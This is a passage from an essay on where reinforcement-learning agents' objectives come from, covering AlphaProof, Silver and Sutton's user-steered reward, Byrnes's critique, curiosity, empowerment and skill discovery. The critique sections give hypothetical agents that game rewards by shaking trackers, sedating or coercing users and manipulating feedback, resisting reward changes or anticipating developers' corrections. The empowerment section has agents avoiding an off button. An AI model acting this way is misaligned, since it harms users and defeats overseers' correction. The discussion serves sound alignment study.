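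### What AlphaProof shows

AlphaProof is Silver and Sutton's best example of an agent that went far beyond the human proofs it started from. It produced about a thousand proofs for each human one and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Silver and Sutton also say that it learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians.

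AlphaProof writes proofs in a formal language precise enough for a computer to check every step. The program proposes a step, and the proving system either rejects it or works out what remains to be proved. When nothing remains, the proof is complete. No mathematician has to judge it, so a bizarre proof counts as much as a familiar one. Experts could hardly have graded a hundred million proofs, and they might have marked down the strangest ones.

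AlphaProof's reward still depends on people, much as AlphaZero's does. People designed the formal language and its rules of inference, and they decided that a proof should count as success. Sutton told Patel that mathematical systems are "in some way given that goal to find the proof". AlphaProof's objective is human-specified in the narrow sense, just as the objective of winning at chess is.

AlphaProof is also weaker evidence for the health assistant than it may seem, because its measurement and its goal are almost the same thing. If the proof checker accepts a proof, the theorem is true, unless the checker has a fault or someone misstated the theorem. Resting heart rate, by contrast, is only a sign of fitness, and a beta blocker will lower it in someone who never exercises.

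Mathematics is also easier because, as Sutton says in Sequoia's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, in games and formal proofs the program can already compute what each move will do. Nearly everywhere else, the agent has to learn the effects of its actions too. AlphaProof works on closed problems with precise rewards, and Silver and Sutton admit that earlier reinforcement learning never got from such problems to open-ended ones whose rewards seem ill-defined.

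### A reward that the user steers

Silver and Sutton cite an argument that pursuing a single measured signal could be enough to produce broad intelligence, because even a simple goal requires many skills in a complicated world. But an agent that pursued only that signal would not do what its users ask, so they sketch a way to let users choose what it pursues.

1. The user states a broad goal, such as "improve my fitness".
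2. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and with the environment, and outputs a single number, the reward. For this goal, it might compute the number from heart rate, sleep and steps taken.
3. The agent learns to get as much of this reward as it can.
4. The user reports how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the network so that it chooses or combines the signals better.

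Silver and Sutton call this a bi-level optimisation. If w stands for the adjustable weights in the reward network, one can write the two levels as

π(w) = the policy with the highest expected return under the reward r_w

w* = the weights for which π(w) gets the best feedback from the user

Suppose the network uses only two signals, thousands of steps a day and hours of sleep, and begins by adding them together. The agent is choosing between two plans. The first has the user out walking before dawn, with 14,000 steps and 6 hours of sleep, and scores 14 + 6 = 20. The second has 9,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep, and scores 9 + 8 = 17. The agent picks the first plan, and the user soon reports being exhausted.

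Training then triples the weight on sleep. The early walks now score 14 + 18 = 32 and the gentler plan scores 9 + 24 = 33, so the agent recommends the gentler plan instead. The system learned from the user's complaint that an hour of sleep should count for as much as three thousand steps, which neither the user nor a programmer had specified.

This reduces human effort. A tracker that takes a reading every minute produces 10,080 readings a week, while the user might give a single rating. Silver and Sutton expect that a small amount of human data could support a great deal of autonomous learning this way.

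Reading rewards from the environment does not remove the human objective, and Silver and Sutton don't suggest that it does. They describe user feedback as "the top-level goal" and the environmental signals as what the agent optimises at the lower level. In their fourth footnote, they add that the user's feedback can be viewed as "a singular reward function forming the agent's overall objective", and the lower-level reward as something the agent constructs to increase that reward. The lower-level reward relates to the feedback roughly as AlphaZero's forecast of a game's result related to the actual result.

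So under this scheme, people judge overall results instead of single actions. The scheme is human-specified in the narrow sense, because people chose user satisfaction as the test of success.

### Who will set the reward at the new companies

Patel asked Sutton what the reward function of a general learning agent would be. "The reward function is arbitrary," Sutton answered. For a chess player the reward is for winning, for a squirrel it may have to do with getting nuts, and for animals generally it is for avoiding pain and acquiring pleasure. Sutton would also reward the agent for coming to understand its environment better, a form of curiosity.

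Calling the reward "arbitrary" is accurate with respect to the learning method, which works the same way whatever the reward is, but the choice of reward can still have consequences. Elsewhere in the interview, Sutton says that without a goal there is no right or wrong and no better or worse, which is close to the first premise of the inheritance argument.

Sutton thinks that reward is a small part of what an agent learns from. Most of the agent's knowledge should be a model of what its actions will lead to, and it can build that model by acting and watching what happens. In principle, an agent could learn a great deal about the world with little help from its reward, but it would still need the reward to decide what to do with that knowledge.

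Both men now run companies built on learning from experience. In London, Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind, InstaDeep*. Huang and Lin, two of its investors, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that its planned "superlearner" will discover all its knowledge for itself, from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, without pretraining or imitation. Sovereign AI (2026), a British state fund that has invested in the company, also emphasises going beyond the limits of human-generated data.

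These descriptions cover the source of the agent's knowledge but not the source of its reward. Kahn writes that in reinforcement learning a model maximises a reward set by the person training it, but this is a journalist's account of the method, not a statement of Ineffable's plans. Huang and Lin add that the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it". Whoever builds such a world decides what there is to learn in it and probably has some idea of what would count as having learned it, so the objective is human-specified at least in the broad sense.

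Sutton started Oak Lab in July 2026 with a former student, Khurram Javed, after leaving John Carmack's company Keen Technologies. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that they want an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Javed says on Sequoia's podcast that systems could learn to do anything from their own experience if one could "remove the humans from the loop".

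Javed is referring to the loop that produces training data. Developers now generate much of this data artificially, and Javed asks who would do so if all the engineers at the big laboratories went on holiday. His example is a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Experts would have to work out what artificial data to give it, but a drone that learned from its own flights could do without those experts. Javed also says of such a drone, "That's what I want". Sutton, similarly, says that an intelligent assistant has to know what its user wants. In both cases, the machine gets its own data to serve a person's goal.

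### How an agent can game a measurement

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Byrnes (2025) agrees with Silver and Sutton that such agents will probably become very powerful, but does not believe that their reward scheme would make the agents safe, or even that it is a step in the right direction.

Part of the objection is specification gaming, which means getting a high reward in a way that the people who set it did not want. In one well-known case, an agent that was supposed to race a boat in the video game Coast Runners scored more by going round in circles collecting points. Byrnes applies the same thinking to Silver and Sutton's own examples. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could take the tracker from its user and attach it to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for the user's sleep could drug the user. An agent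 with five years to improve someone's Spanish could first gather money and other resources by any means available, then use them to hire tutors or bribe the examiner.

Better instruments, such as a tracker that could distinguish a wrist from a paint shaker, would prevent some of this. They wouldn't help in another case Byrnes imagines, where an agent forces its user to exercise under threat of death. The tracker accurately counts the steps the user takes, but that count leaves out nearly everything else the user cares about, including being free to stop.

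All of these examples except the boat are thought experiments about agents much more capable than a fitness app. They show what the reward would favour if an agent could do such things, but they don't show that a particular agent will.

Silver discusses this kind of failure in a podcast that Byrnes quotes in part. The standard example is a machine told to make paperclips that covers the world with them. Silver says a system whose overall goal is human well-being would notice that it was causing distress and change the combination of signals it was optimising. A person could tell it, "I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". He adds that he doesn't want to claim to have the answers and that making this safe will take an enormous amount of research.

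Silver and Sutton also compare this to how people set goals for one another, notice when someone is gaming them, and change the goals. They argue that a reward network could do the same for an agent. For example, it could change the goal of an agent that makes paperclips before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They concede that, as with human goals, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

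Byrnes replies that distress signals are measurements too. If human feedback is part of the reward, the agent can get a higher reward without making anyone's life better, by forcing people to give good feedback or altering them so that they show less distress.

### Choosing among bad rewards

As a second safeguard, Silver and Sutton's scheme lets the user's feedback change the reward itself. Byrnes interprets this as a small learning system inside the reward function that weights each of, say, a hundred measurements based on whether the user presses a "good" or a "bad" button. He calls the set of possible rewards "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If every combination of weights leads a capable agent to do something terrible, choosing cleverly among them will not help.

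Two dimensions are enough to see the problem. The table adds two of Byrnes's tricks to the fitness example, with invented numbers.

| Plan | Steps (thousands) | Sleep (hours) | Equal weights | Sleep counts triple | Sleep only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early walks | 14 | 6 | 20 | 32 | 6 |
| Gentler plan | 9 | 8 | 17 | 33 | 8 |
| Tracker on a paint shaker | 60 | 8 | 68 | 84 | 8 |
| Sedation | 0 | 16 | 16 | 48 | 16 |

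The user's complaint helped when the only plans were the early walks and the gentler one. Once the agent can use the paint shaker, that plan scores highest under both sets of weights. If the user finds out and training removes the weight on steps, sedation scores highest instead. For any weights that are not negative and not both zero, the highest-scoring plan is either the paint shaker or sedation.

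Designers could add more signals or a cap on sleep, and a cap would help with these four plans, but Byrnes expects a capable agent to find another trick that the new rule does not cover. Byrnes invites people to propose a reward function for human well-being and offers to explain how an agent could game it. The concern is reasonable, but nobody has shown that every reward function fails. Byrnes thinks a good one probably exists, though nobody yet knows what it is.

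The agent's incentives also depend on whether it pursues the lower-level reward or the user's feedback. In the strict two-level version, the agent pursues only its current mixture of signals, so it has a reason to stop the user from changing the mixture, just as the corridor agent that was rewarded for the right-hand cell would not agree to switch to the left. In the version in Silver and Sutton's footnote, the agent's real objective is the feedback, so it has no reason to protect any particular mixture but does have a reason to manipulate the person giving the feedback. Byrnes doubts that the two versions are equivalent and objects to both.

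One way to limit the danger is to give the agent a short horizon, for example by rewarding it for the user's fitness over the next hour. Such an agent gains little from a long campaign to take control. Byrnes grants that this might help, but it gives up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Another group at DeepMind, working on a method called MONA, also studies effective strategies that people don't understand, but aims to prevent them. A human rater who rejects every plan she can't understand will reject some brilliant ones, and such rejections are part of the limit on what agents can achieve that Silver and Sutton want to remove.

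### Knowing what people feel

Silver's answer relies on the agent understanding when people are unhappy. Byrnes agrees that a capable agent would understand this, but denies that it would therefore care. Suppose you see Ahmed waiting in a queue and learn that people who wait there get ice cream. You will join the queue only if you already like ice cream. Knowing what Ahmed wants doesn't make you care whether he gets it either, since hunters think carefully about what their prey wants without caring about its welfare.

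The corridor argument also applies to people. An agent can learn from experience that an action makes someone cry, but not whether to take that action more or less often. Most humans find other people's distress unpleasant in itself, which Byrnes attributes to social drives in the brain's reward function. Nobody understands these drives well enough to copy them.

Language models are a partial exception because in pretraining they acquire behaviour by observing it. A model that sees people write a kind reply in some situation learns to write a kind reply in that situation. An agent that learns only from its own actions doesn't acquire behaviour this way. Huang and Lin present the lack of imitation as an attraction of Ineffable's plan, but on Byrnes's account, leaving out imitation also removes the main reason today's models behave somewhat like decent people.

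Byrnes also predicts that such an agent would almost certainly be indifferent to human life and would cooperate only while it benefited from doing so. That is harder to establish, partly because a reward function doesn't completely determine what an agent will pursue. The agent chooses plans by its learned forecast of reward, which can be wrong about things it has never tried. Byrnes gives the example of a person who never discovers how intensely rewarding an addictive drug would be, because they expect it to be bad and avoid it. An agent might, by luck, avoid the worst ways to game its reward because it likewise expects them to be bad. Byrnes considers this possible but unlikely, and Silver and Sutton have given no reason to expect it.

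Sutton has objected to this way of thinking about future AI. "They don't even exist yet. And already we're worried," he said in a talk, and he asked whether the threat was a property of the machines or something people were projecting onto them. Byrnes answers that Silver and Sutton also try to work out what future agents will do by reasoning about their algorithms. If that method can fairly be used to predict the agents' abilities, it should also apply to their motives.

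### What people still have to choose

Grounding rewards in the environment means that no person has to judge each action, so the agent is less limited by what that person can imagine. Someone still has to choose what to measure. In the user-guided scheme, designers share this choice with users, who state the goal after the agent has been built and keep correcting it. The inheritance argument's claim that designers supply the final criterion therefore needs a small amendment, because designers decide that the user's satisfaction will count but leave users to decide what satisfies them.

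Someone could try to avoid choosing a signal by picking one at random from Silver and Sutton's list, but many of the signals depend on human standards anyway. Exam results, profits and "likes" exist because people set up institutions to record what they valued, and an examiner has already decided which answers are right. Distance and speed don't depend on such standards, since a distance is long whether or not anyone approves of it. If the random pick were distance, the agent would keep travelling for a reward that nobody chose for a task. That reward would fall outside the narrow sense for the same reason as the corridor agent's random rewards, and the agent would be about as useful as the corridor agent.

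In practice, developers would intervene to correct such an agent. Byrnes says they get good results from reinforcement learning today by training an agent, seeing what it does, switching it off if they don't like it, changing the reward or the environment, and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working until agents can foresee the correction and plan around it. Until then, the reward an agent ends up with is one that people have looked at and decided to keep, however many sensors it uses.

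## Curiosity, empowerment and skill discovery

Rewards based on step counts or exam marks suit only some tasks. Intrinsic rewards are meant to avoid this limitation. The agent's own code computes them with a fixed formula that includes nothing specific to a task, so a programmer can use the same formula for a robot, a maze or a video game.

An agent that learned something worthwhile this way would be a stronger counterexample to the inheritance argument than the corridor agent with random rewards.

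### Curiosity as prediction error

In the best-known version, the agent gets a reward for being wrong about what will happen next. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, use one network to turn each observation s into a short list of numbers, φ(s), called its features. Another network predicts the features of the next observation from the current features and the agent's action. The reward is

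rₜ = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

where φ̂ is the prediction, φ is what the agent then observed, and η sets the scale.

Suppose η is 1 and the only feature is 1 when a door is open and 0 when it is shut. Pressing a button always opens the door, but the agent at first predicts 0.5. Its first press gives a reward of ½ × 0.5², or 0.125. Training then moves the prediction towards 1, and once it reaches 0.9, another press gives only 0.005. The agent now gets more reward by trying something else.

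A curiosity reward therefore shrinks as the agent learns. In the three-cell corridor, where moves never fail, it would eventually fall to 0 for every move, and all policies would then earn the same reward.

The choice of features matters a great deal, because an agent that had to predict every pixel could earn rewards forever by watching leaves move in a breeze. Pathak and colleagues want features that cover only what the agent controls and what can affect it, such as another vehicle. They train the feature network to predict, from two successive observations, which action the agent took between them. Leaves don't help with that prediction, so the network isn't trained to represent them. The designers don't have to list the interesting objects by hand, but they still decide what kind of thing the agent should be curious about. The method can also leave out things that are important to the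 agent but that its latest action didn't affect.

### Fifty-four environments without a score

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two mazes. It used the game scores only to measure how well the agents had done.

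Burda and colleagues also removed a less obvious source of information, the signal that a game has ended. Training code normally stops counting rewards at that point. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, an agent can then get a high score from a reward of +1 for each step it stays alive. The researchers therefore treated death as an ordinary move back to the start of the game. The agents avoided dying anyway, because they could already predict the start of the game well and earned little reward there.

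Agents that used action-guessing features scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents that used features from an untrained network with random weights did so in 70%. Agents that predicted raw pixels did badly everywhere. The action-guessing features seemed to carry over better to new levels of Mario, including one with a different colour scheme where the random features gave no benefit.

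Random play is easy to beat, and the curious agents matched agents trained on the real score only in some games. Some of what they learned was still impressive for 2018. An agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of Mario discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies became so long that they broke the program running the game. A simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", learned something like walking.

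Nobody had written a reward for any of these tasks, or a test of success that produced one. In the narrow sense, humans did not specify these agents' objectives, and the agents still learned things that people recognise as skills.

### Why curiosity raised the scores

In Breakout, a curiosity-driven agent can collect points it never sees. As the ball removes bricks, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict, so hitting more bricks earns more curiosity reward as well as points. Running out of lives brings back the full wall, which earns little curiosity reward because the agent has seen it many times.

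Burda and colleagues suspect that games are unusually well suited to curiosity. Game designers want players to keep going, so they put new rooms and enemies ahead and send players back to familiar ground when they make a mistake. A player who looks for novelty will therefore usually make progress. On this view, people influenced what the agents learned through the design of the games instead of through the reward.

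The scores had no influence on training. If a publisher reversed the sign of every score, the curious agents would play as before but do worse than random play in 75% of the Atari games. Curiosity tends to lead to higher scores because of how people build games, but in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random play even with the ordinary score.

The objection is weaker for the walking robot because nobody designed its track to contain a series of surprises, although someone did design its legs. Outside games, there is no general reason to expect the least predictable action to be good; in a chemical plant, for example, it might be starting a fire.

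### The noisy television

Suppose the room with the door also has a lamp, and pressing the lamp's button lights it half the time, at random. The agent's best prediction is 0.5, so every press earns a reward of 0.125, however often it has pressed before. Once the agent has learned about the door, its best policy is to press the lamp's button forever. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, because a screen full of static would have the same effect.

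Burda and colleagues tested the noisy-television problem in a maze with nine rooms. An agent whose only reward was +1 for reaching the farthest room never found it. With a curiosity reward added, the agent learned to reach the room every time in most training runs. When they added a television and an action that let the agent change the channel at random, learning became much slower, although some agents still learned to reach the room reliably in long runs.

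Features trained to guess the agent's action did not solve the problem, even though they should exclude things the agent doesn't affect, such as leaves in a breeze. This is probably because the agent could change the TV channel. A new picture is good evidence that the agent has just done so, so the features have to represent the picture, but the agent still can't predict which picture will come next.

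This can happen without true randomness. An agent whose network is too small to learn chess could get as much reward from watching a chess program as from watching static.

One remedy is to reward learning progress instead of error. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that an agent should get a reward only for things that are hard to predict but learnable, and Kaplan and Oudeyer later developed a version that rewards improvements in prediction. In its simplest form, the reward is

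r = (error before training) − (error after training)

for the same kind of event. Learning about the door reduces the error from 0.125 to 0.005, which earns 0.12. The error for the lamp stays at 0.125 and earns nothing. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in the survey *Empowerment*, describe an agent of Schmidhuber's type as avoiding both what is fully predictable and what is purely random.

Learning progress is harder to measure than prediction error. The agent has to decide which events are of the same kind, and it can mistake luck for learning. If it predicts 0.6 for the lamp, the error is 0.08 when the lamp lights and 0.18 when it doesn't, so a run in which the lamp happens to light more often would look like an improvement. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress.

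A more principled remedy is to reward information about the environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes two kinds of "knowledge-seeking" agent proposed by Laurent Orseau and colleagues. Both assign a probability to each environment they might be in, and update these probabilities as they observe. An entropy-seeking agent tries to make observations to which it had assigned a low probability. An information-seeking agent maximises

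expected gain = H(environment) − E[H(environment | observation)]

where H is entropy, the agent's uncertainty measured in bits, and E averages over what it might observe.

Suppose the agent thinks the door's button is equally likely to always open the door or never open it, and already knows that the lamp is random. Pressing either button produces an observation with one bit of surprise, but only the door's button removes a bit of uncertainty about the environment. An entropy-seeking agent therefore keeps returning to sources of noise such as the lamp, while an information-seeking agent does not.

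| Reward | Door, at first | Door, once learned | Lamp, at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.125 | 0.005 | 0.125 |
| Learning progress | 0.12 | about 0 | 0 |
| Surprise (bits) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Information gain (bits) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Information gain also works when an outcome is partly learnable and partly random. Suppose an agent is in one of two equally likely environments, and a faulty door opens 90% of the time in one and 10% of the time in the other. The agent can expect to gain 0.53 bits from its first press and 0.21 bits from its second. The reward falls toward zero as the agent learns which environment it is in, even though the door never becomes fully predictable.

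An information-seeking agent cannot expect to gain more information than its initial uncertainty, which is one bit in this example. Once it has gained that bit, it knows which environment it is in, but every action is worth nothing to it, so it has no reason to do anything there. It can also learn only about differences between the environments on its list, and somebody had to write down or define that list.

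### Empowerment

Curiosity helps an agent find out how its environment works, whereas empowerment gives it a preference between states once it knows. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, a paper from 2005, proposed it as an alternative to designing a new utility function for every system. They define the empowerment of an agent that looks n steps ahead as

𝔈 = max I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

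A stands for the agent's actions and S for its later sensor readings. I is mutual information, the number of bits that the readings give about the actions, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. Engineers call the same quantity channel capacity, the most information that a noisy telephone line can carry reliably. Here the agent sends a message with its actions and receives it through its sensors. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent could produce.

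In the corridor, an agent in the middle cell can be in any of three cells after one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. At either end it can be in only two, which gives 1 bit. An agent that maximises one-step empowerment therefore goes to the middle and stays there, as it would if someone had put the reward in that cell.

With a horizon of two steps, the agent can reach all three cells from anywhere. Empowerment is then 1.58 bits everywhere, so the agent has no reason to prefer the middle. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do everything from everywhere gets no guidance from empowerment. Someone has to pick a horizon that is neither too short nor too long for the environment.

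The choice can have large effects. If the left cell has the off button again, the agent will avoid it, because an agent that is off can reach only one state, so its empowerment is 0. Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with death.

Suppose we replace "off" with ten harmless sleeping states, as in Thorstad's Dreamland, and let the agent move between any two of them in one step. Its one-step empowerment is 3.32 bits when asleep and at most 1.58 bits when awake, so it presses the button. With a horizon of two steps, an agent in the left cell can reach all thirteen states, which gives it an empowerment of 3.70 bits, so it stays awake beside the button. The designer's choice of horizon, n, therefore determines whether the agent sleeps.

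Empowerment depends on the agent's sensors as well as the horizon. Salge and colleagues describe a grid with a box that the agent can push. If the agent can't sense the box, every cell has the same empowerment. If it can, empowerment is higher near the box, because the agent can tell apart outcomes it could already cause. They suggest that a designer could give an agent a location sensor to make it concentrate on changing its location. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes this choice in the empowerment formula, as a matrix that selects which parts of the future state the agent should try to control.

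Klyubin and colleagues call empowerment "universal" because it can account for many separate goals. A bacterium with more sugar can reach more places, a chimpanzee with higher status has more possible mates, and a person with more money has more options. Whether having options helps an agent with a task that someone sets later is partly a mathematical question.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) gives a mixed answer. It proves that states with high empowerment are central, meaning that the agent can reach very different futures from them. In one of the paper's grids, a key gives access to extra rooms. The agent fetches the key, then waits in the middle of the area it has opened up.

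They also consider an agent that has learned a set of behaviours and picks the best one once it knows its reward. If the number of states is finite and the reward is drawn at random in a way that treats them all alike, the agent's average return is at least about half the mutual information between its behaviours and the states they lead to, measured with natural logarithms. This is only a minimum, and more empowerment doesn't always mean a better result. A state with two reliable exits can have more empowerment than one with three unreliable exits and still be a worse place to wait for an unknown task.

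The guarantee fails if the likely rewards depend on things that the agent's options don't affect. It also fails in continuous spaces, where an agent can have many options whose differences don't matter to whoever sets the task. A robot finger that could reach 1,024 distinct points within a millimetre would have ten bits of empowerment, but any reward that varied smoothly with position would be nearly the same at all of them.

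### Skills that can be told apart

Ji and colleagues distinguish the control an agent could have from the control it exercises. A hiker on a summit could take many routes down, and exercises that control by taking a different one each day. Skill discovery trains an agent to exercise the control it has. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) presents one such method, called DIAYN.

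At the start of each episode, the program draws a skill number z at random, and the agent acts with that number as an extra input. A separate network, the discriminator, looks at each state the agent visits and guesses the skill. The reward is

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill and p is the probability with which the program drew it.

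Suppose there are two skills, each drawn half the time. If one always stays at the left of the corridor and the other at the right, the discriminator identifies each skill with certainty and the reward is log 1 − log 0.5, or 0.69. If both skills often visit the middle, the discriminator can do no better than chance there and the reward is 0. The reward therefore pushes the skills apart, but it doesn't determine which one goes left. Eysenbach and colleagues show that, on a square grid, one optimal pair of skills divides the top half from the bottom and another divides the left half from the right. The full method also encourages random actions, so a skill must stay well away from the others to remain recognisable.

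With no task reward, a simulated cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A simulated ant learned to jump and to walk in many kinds of curves, though never in a straight line. In several standard tests, at least one of the learned skills solved the task, but Eysenbach and colleagues had to use the task reward to find out which one. Agents that continued training from the best skill learned the task faster than agents that started from scratch.

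The features mattered here too. In one task, an ant had to walk to a series of points. When Eysenbach and colleagues gave the discriminator only the ant's centre of mass, the skills had to differ in where the ant went, and the ant performed better. They present this as a way to add supervision when it is available.

A smaller choice, and one that is harder to notice, is whether to include the constant term log p(z) in the reward. Without it, the reward could never be above 0, because log q is at most 0, and the best policy would be to end the episode as soon as possible. Including the term makes the reward at least 0 whenever the discriminator does no worse than chance, so the agent has a reason to keep going. Eysenbach and colleagues note that one can remove the term for tasks in which finishing quickly is desirable, such as driving an underpowered car up a hill. Doing so means that a person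 has used knowledge of the task to adjust a reward that was supposed to work without it.

### What the skills cover and what they miss

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what such methods could achieve in an ideal case. They describe each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later time discounted, much like the visit counts for the corridor. The achievable sets of shares form a polytope, a solid with flat faces.

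For any reward that depends only on the state, some policy at a corner of this solid is optimal, and every corner is optimal for some reward. A complete set of skills would therefore include every corner. Maximising the mutual information between skills and states puts skills only at corners, so each skill the ideal method learns is optimal for some reward.

However, it doesn't find all the corners. Except in special cases, there are at most as many distinct skills as states, while the number of corners can be as large as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With ten states and four actions, there are at most ten distinct skills but there could be about a million corners. Training the network with more skills only produces duplicates.

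The method can miss useful behaviour even in a very small environment. Suppose a robot starts in a hall and stays permanently in whichever room it enters. It can go straight to the kitchen, go straight to the study, or dither, which keeps it in the hall for a while before it enters one of the rooms at random.

| Policy | Hall | Kitchen | Study | Distance from the average of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
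| Go to the kitchen | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.90 bits |
| Go to the study | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0.90 bits |
| Dither | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.06 bits |

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of shares differs from another. The method keeps only the policies farthest from the average, so it learns to go to the kitchen and to the study but not to dither. If someone later rewards time in the hall, the best learned skill earns only half as much as dithering would.

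The same paper proves that these skills are still the best preparation in a particular sense. Let ρ be the shares of time with which an agent starts. An opponent then picks the worst reward r for that starting point, and the agent adapts to new shares ρ*. The theorem is

min over ρ, max over r, min over ρ* of [ regret(ρ*, r) + KL(ρ* ‖ ρ) ] = max I(s; z)

Regret is the gap between the best possible return and the adapted agent's return, and the KL term penalizes moving away from the starting point. The best starting point is the average of the skills, which the agent gets by drawing a skill at random and following it. In the example, this average is 0.90 bits from both the kitchen and the study policies, slightly better than the 0.95 bits for an agent that starts by dithering.

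So an agent that doesn't know its future reward can still have a well-defined best way to prepare for it. But the theorem concerns the worst-case reward, not the average or likely one. It also assumes that the agent can directly adjust how it divides its time. A real agent adjusts a network's weights and has to explore to find out how this changes where it goes. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their model of adaptation is somewhat unrealistic.

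### Control over the agent's own knowledge

Both empowerment and skill discovery depend on what counts as a different state, which a designer usually decides. In *Agent-centric learning*, Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent may become too specialised to the description of the environment it was given. They propose rewarding the agent for its control over its own knowledge, which they call representational empowerment.

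The agent keeps a library of knowledge, Z, such as a set of small programs. It imagines applying a sequence of edits, ω, to get a new library, Z′. The reward is

RepEmp(Z) = max I(Z′; ω | Z), where I(Z′; ω | Z) = H(Z′ | Z) − H(Z′ | Z, ω)

The first entropy is high if the edits can produce many different libraries, and the second is low if each edit has a predictable result. If eight edits reliably lead to eight different libraries, the reward is 3 bits. If there are only four edits, and each leads at random to one of two libraries that no other edit can produce, eight libraries are still possible but the reward falls to 2 bits.

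One example is an agent that learns to play melodies. It has one program for raising the pitch and another for lowering it, and can replace both with a more general program that takes the direction as an input. It can also combine a program for repeating a pattern with one for broken chords. A huge network that might produce any melody would not earn a high reward if small changes to it had unpredictable effects, because the agent couldn't control the results.

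The designer's choice is now inside the agent, but someone still has to provide the list of edits and a rule for when two libraries count as different. If renaming a program counted as a difference, an agent that could rename its programs in 1,024 ways would earn ten bits without having learned anything about music.

The proposal also keeps an ordinary reward. The agent's curator maintains the library and is rewarded for representational empowerment. Its executor uses the library to play each melody and is rewarded for matching a target. New programs become candidates for the library because they helped with that task.

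### Does a universal formula carry a human purpose?

If nobody adjusts them for a particular task, all these rewards are "human-specified" only in the broad sense, not the narrow one. A person still wrote the formula, and usually also chose the features or sensors, the horizon and the environment.

One reply is that a formula such as prediction error contains no human aim, and the person who installs it may not know what the agent will do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version of empowerment in which later actions can respond to what has happened so far, and points out that it has no variable for a goal. Klyubin and colleagues similarly argue that if empowerment guided evolution, an animal that could make a flash of light in the dark would keep both its eyes and the ability to flash, even if the flash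 was useless.

The reply is right that a formula for prediction error doesn't specify Breakout or walking. Even the features don't have to reflect human judgement, because agents with random features still beat random play in most Atari games. These agents learned useful behaviour even though one of the designer's choices was left to chance, whereas the corridor agent with random rewards did not.

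But there are several universal formulas, and they produce different behaviour. In the room with two buttons, an agent rewarded for prediction error ends up at the lamp, while one rewarded for information gain presses the door's button and is then indifferent. Reversing the sign, so that the agent minimises surprise, would make it avoid the lamp. Other researchers reward the variety of paths an agent takes. These formulas are equally general, so generality can't be the reason for picking one. People pick a formula for the behaviour they expect it to produce. Pathak and colleagues wanted agents to explore and to learn skills that might be useful later, which is a human purpose, though a broad one.

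People also decide which results to keep. The simulated cheetah learned to run and to fall over from the same reward, which was as high for a fall that the discriminator could recognise as for a sprint.

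## Gathering experience first and naming the goal later

Another proposal is to let an agent learn about its environment without any reward, and give it a reward only when somebody has a task for it. This goes further than curiosity, because curious agents still collect rewards throughout training, even if nobody designed those rewards for a particular task.

### One dataset for every later reward

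*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides learning into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for a number of episodes and records the states it visits and the actions it takes, but receives no reward. In the planning phase, someone gives the agent a reward function, and it has to compute a good policy from its records without acting any further.

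The practical reason to gather experience first is that developers often settle on a reward function by trial and error. A team that wants a robot to carry drinks might reward speed, see the drinks spill, and then add a penalty for tilting the tray. With an ordinary learning algorithm, the robot may have to gather new data after each change.

Jin and colleagues proved that one dataset can serve for all the changes. With high probability, the agent can compute a policy for any number of later reward functions, each with an expected total reward within ε of the best possible. If there are S states, A actions and H steps in an episode, the number of episodes it needs is at most about

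H⁵S²A / ε²

leaving out constants, logarithms and a term that matters less as ε shrinks. They also proved that no algorithm can give this guarantee with fewer than about H²S²A/ε² episodes. Doubling the number of actions therefore doubles the data needed, and doubling the number of states quadruples it. The effect of longer episodes is less certain, since the two bounds contain different powers of H.

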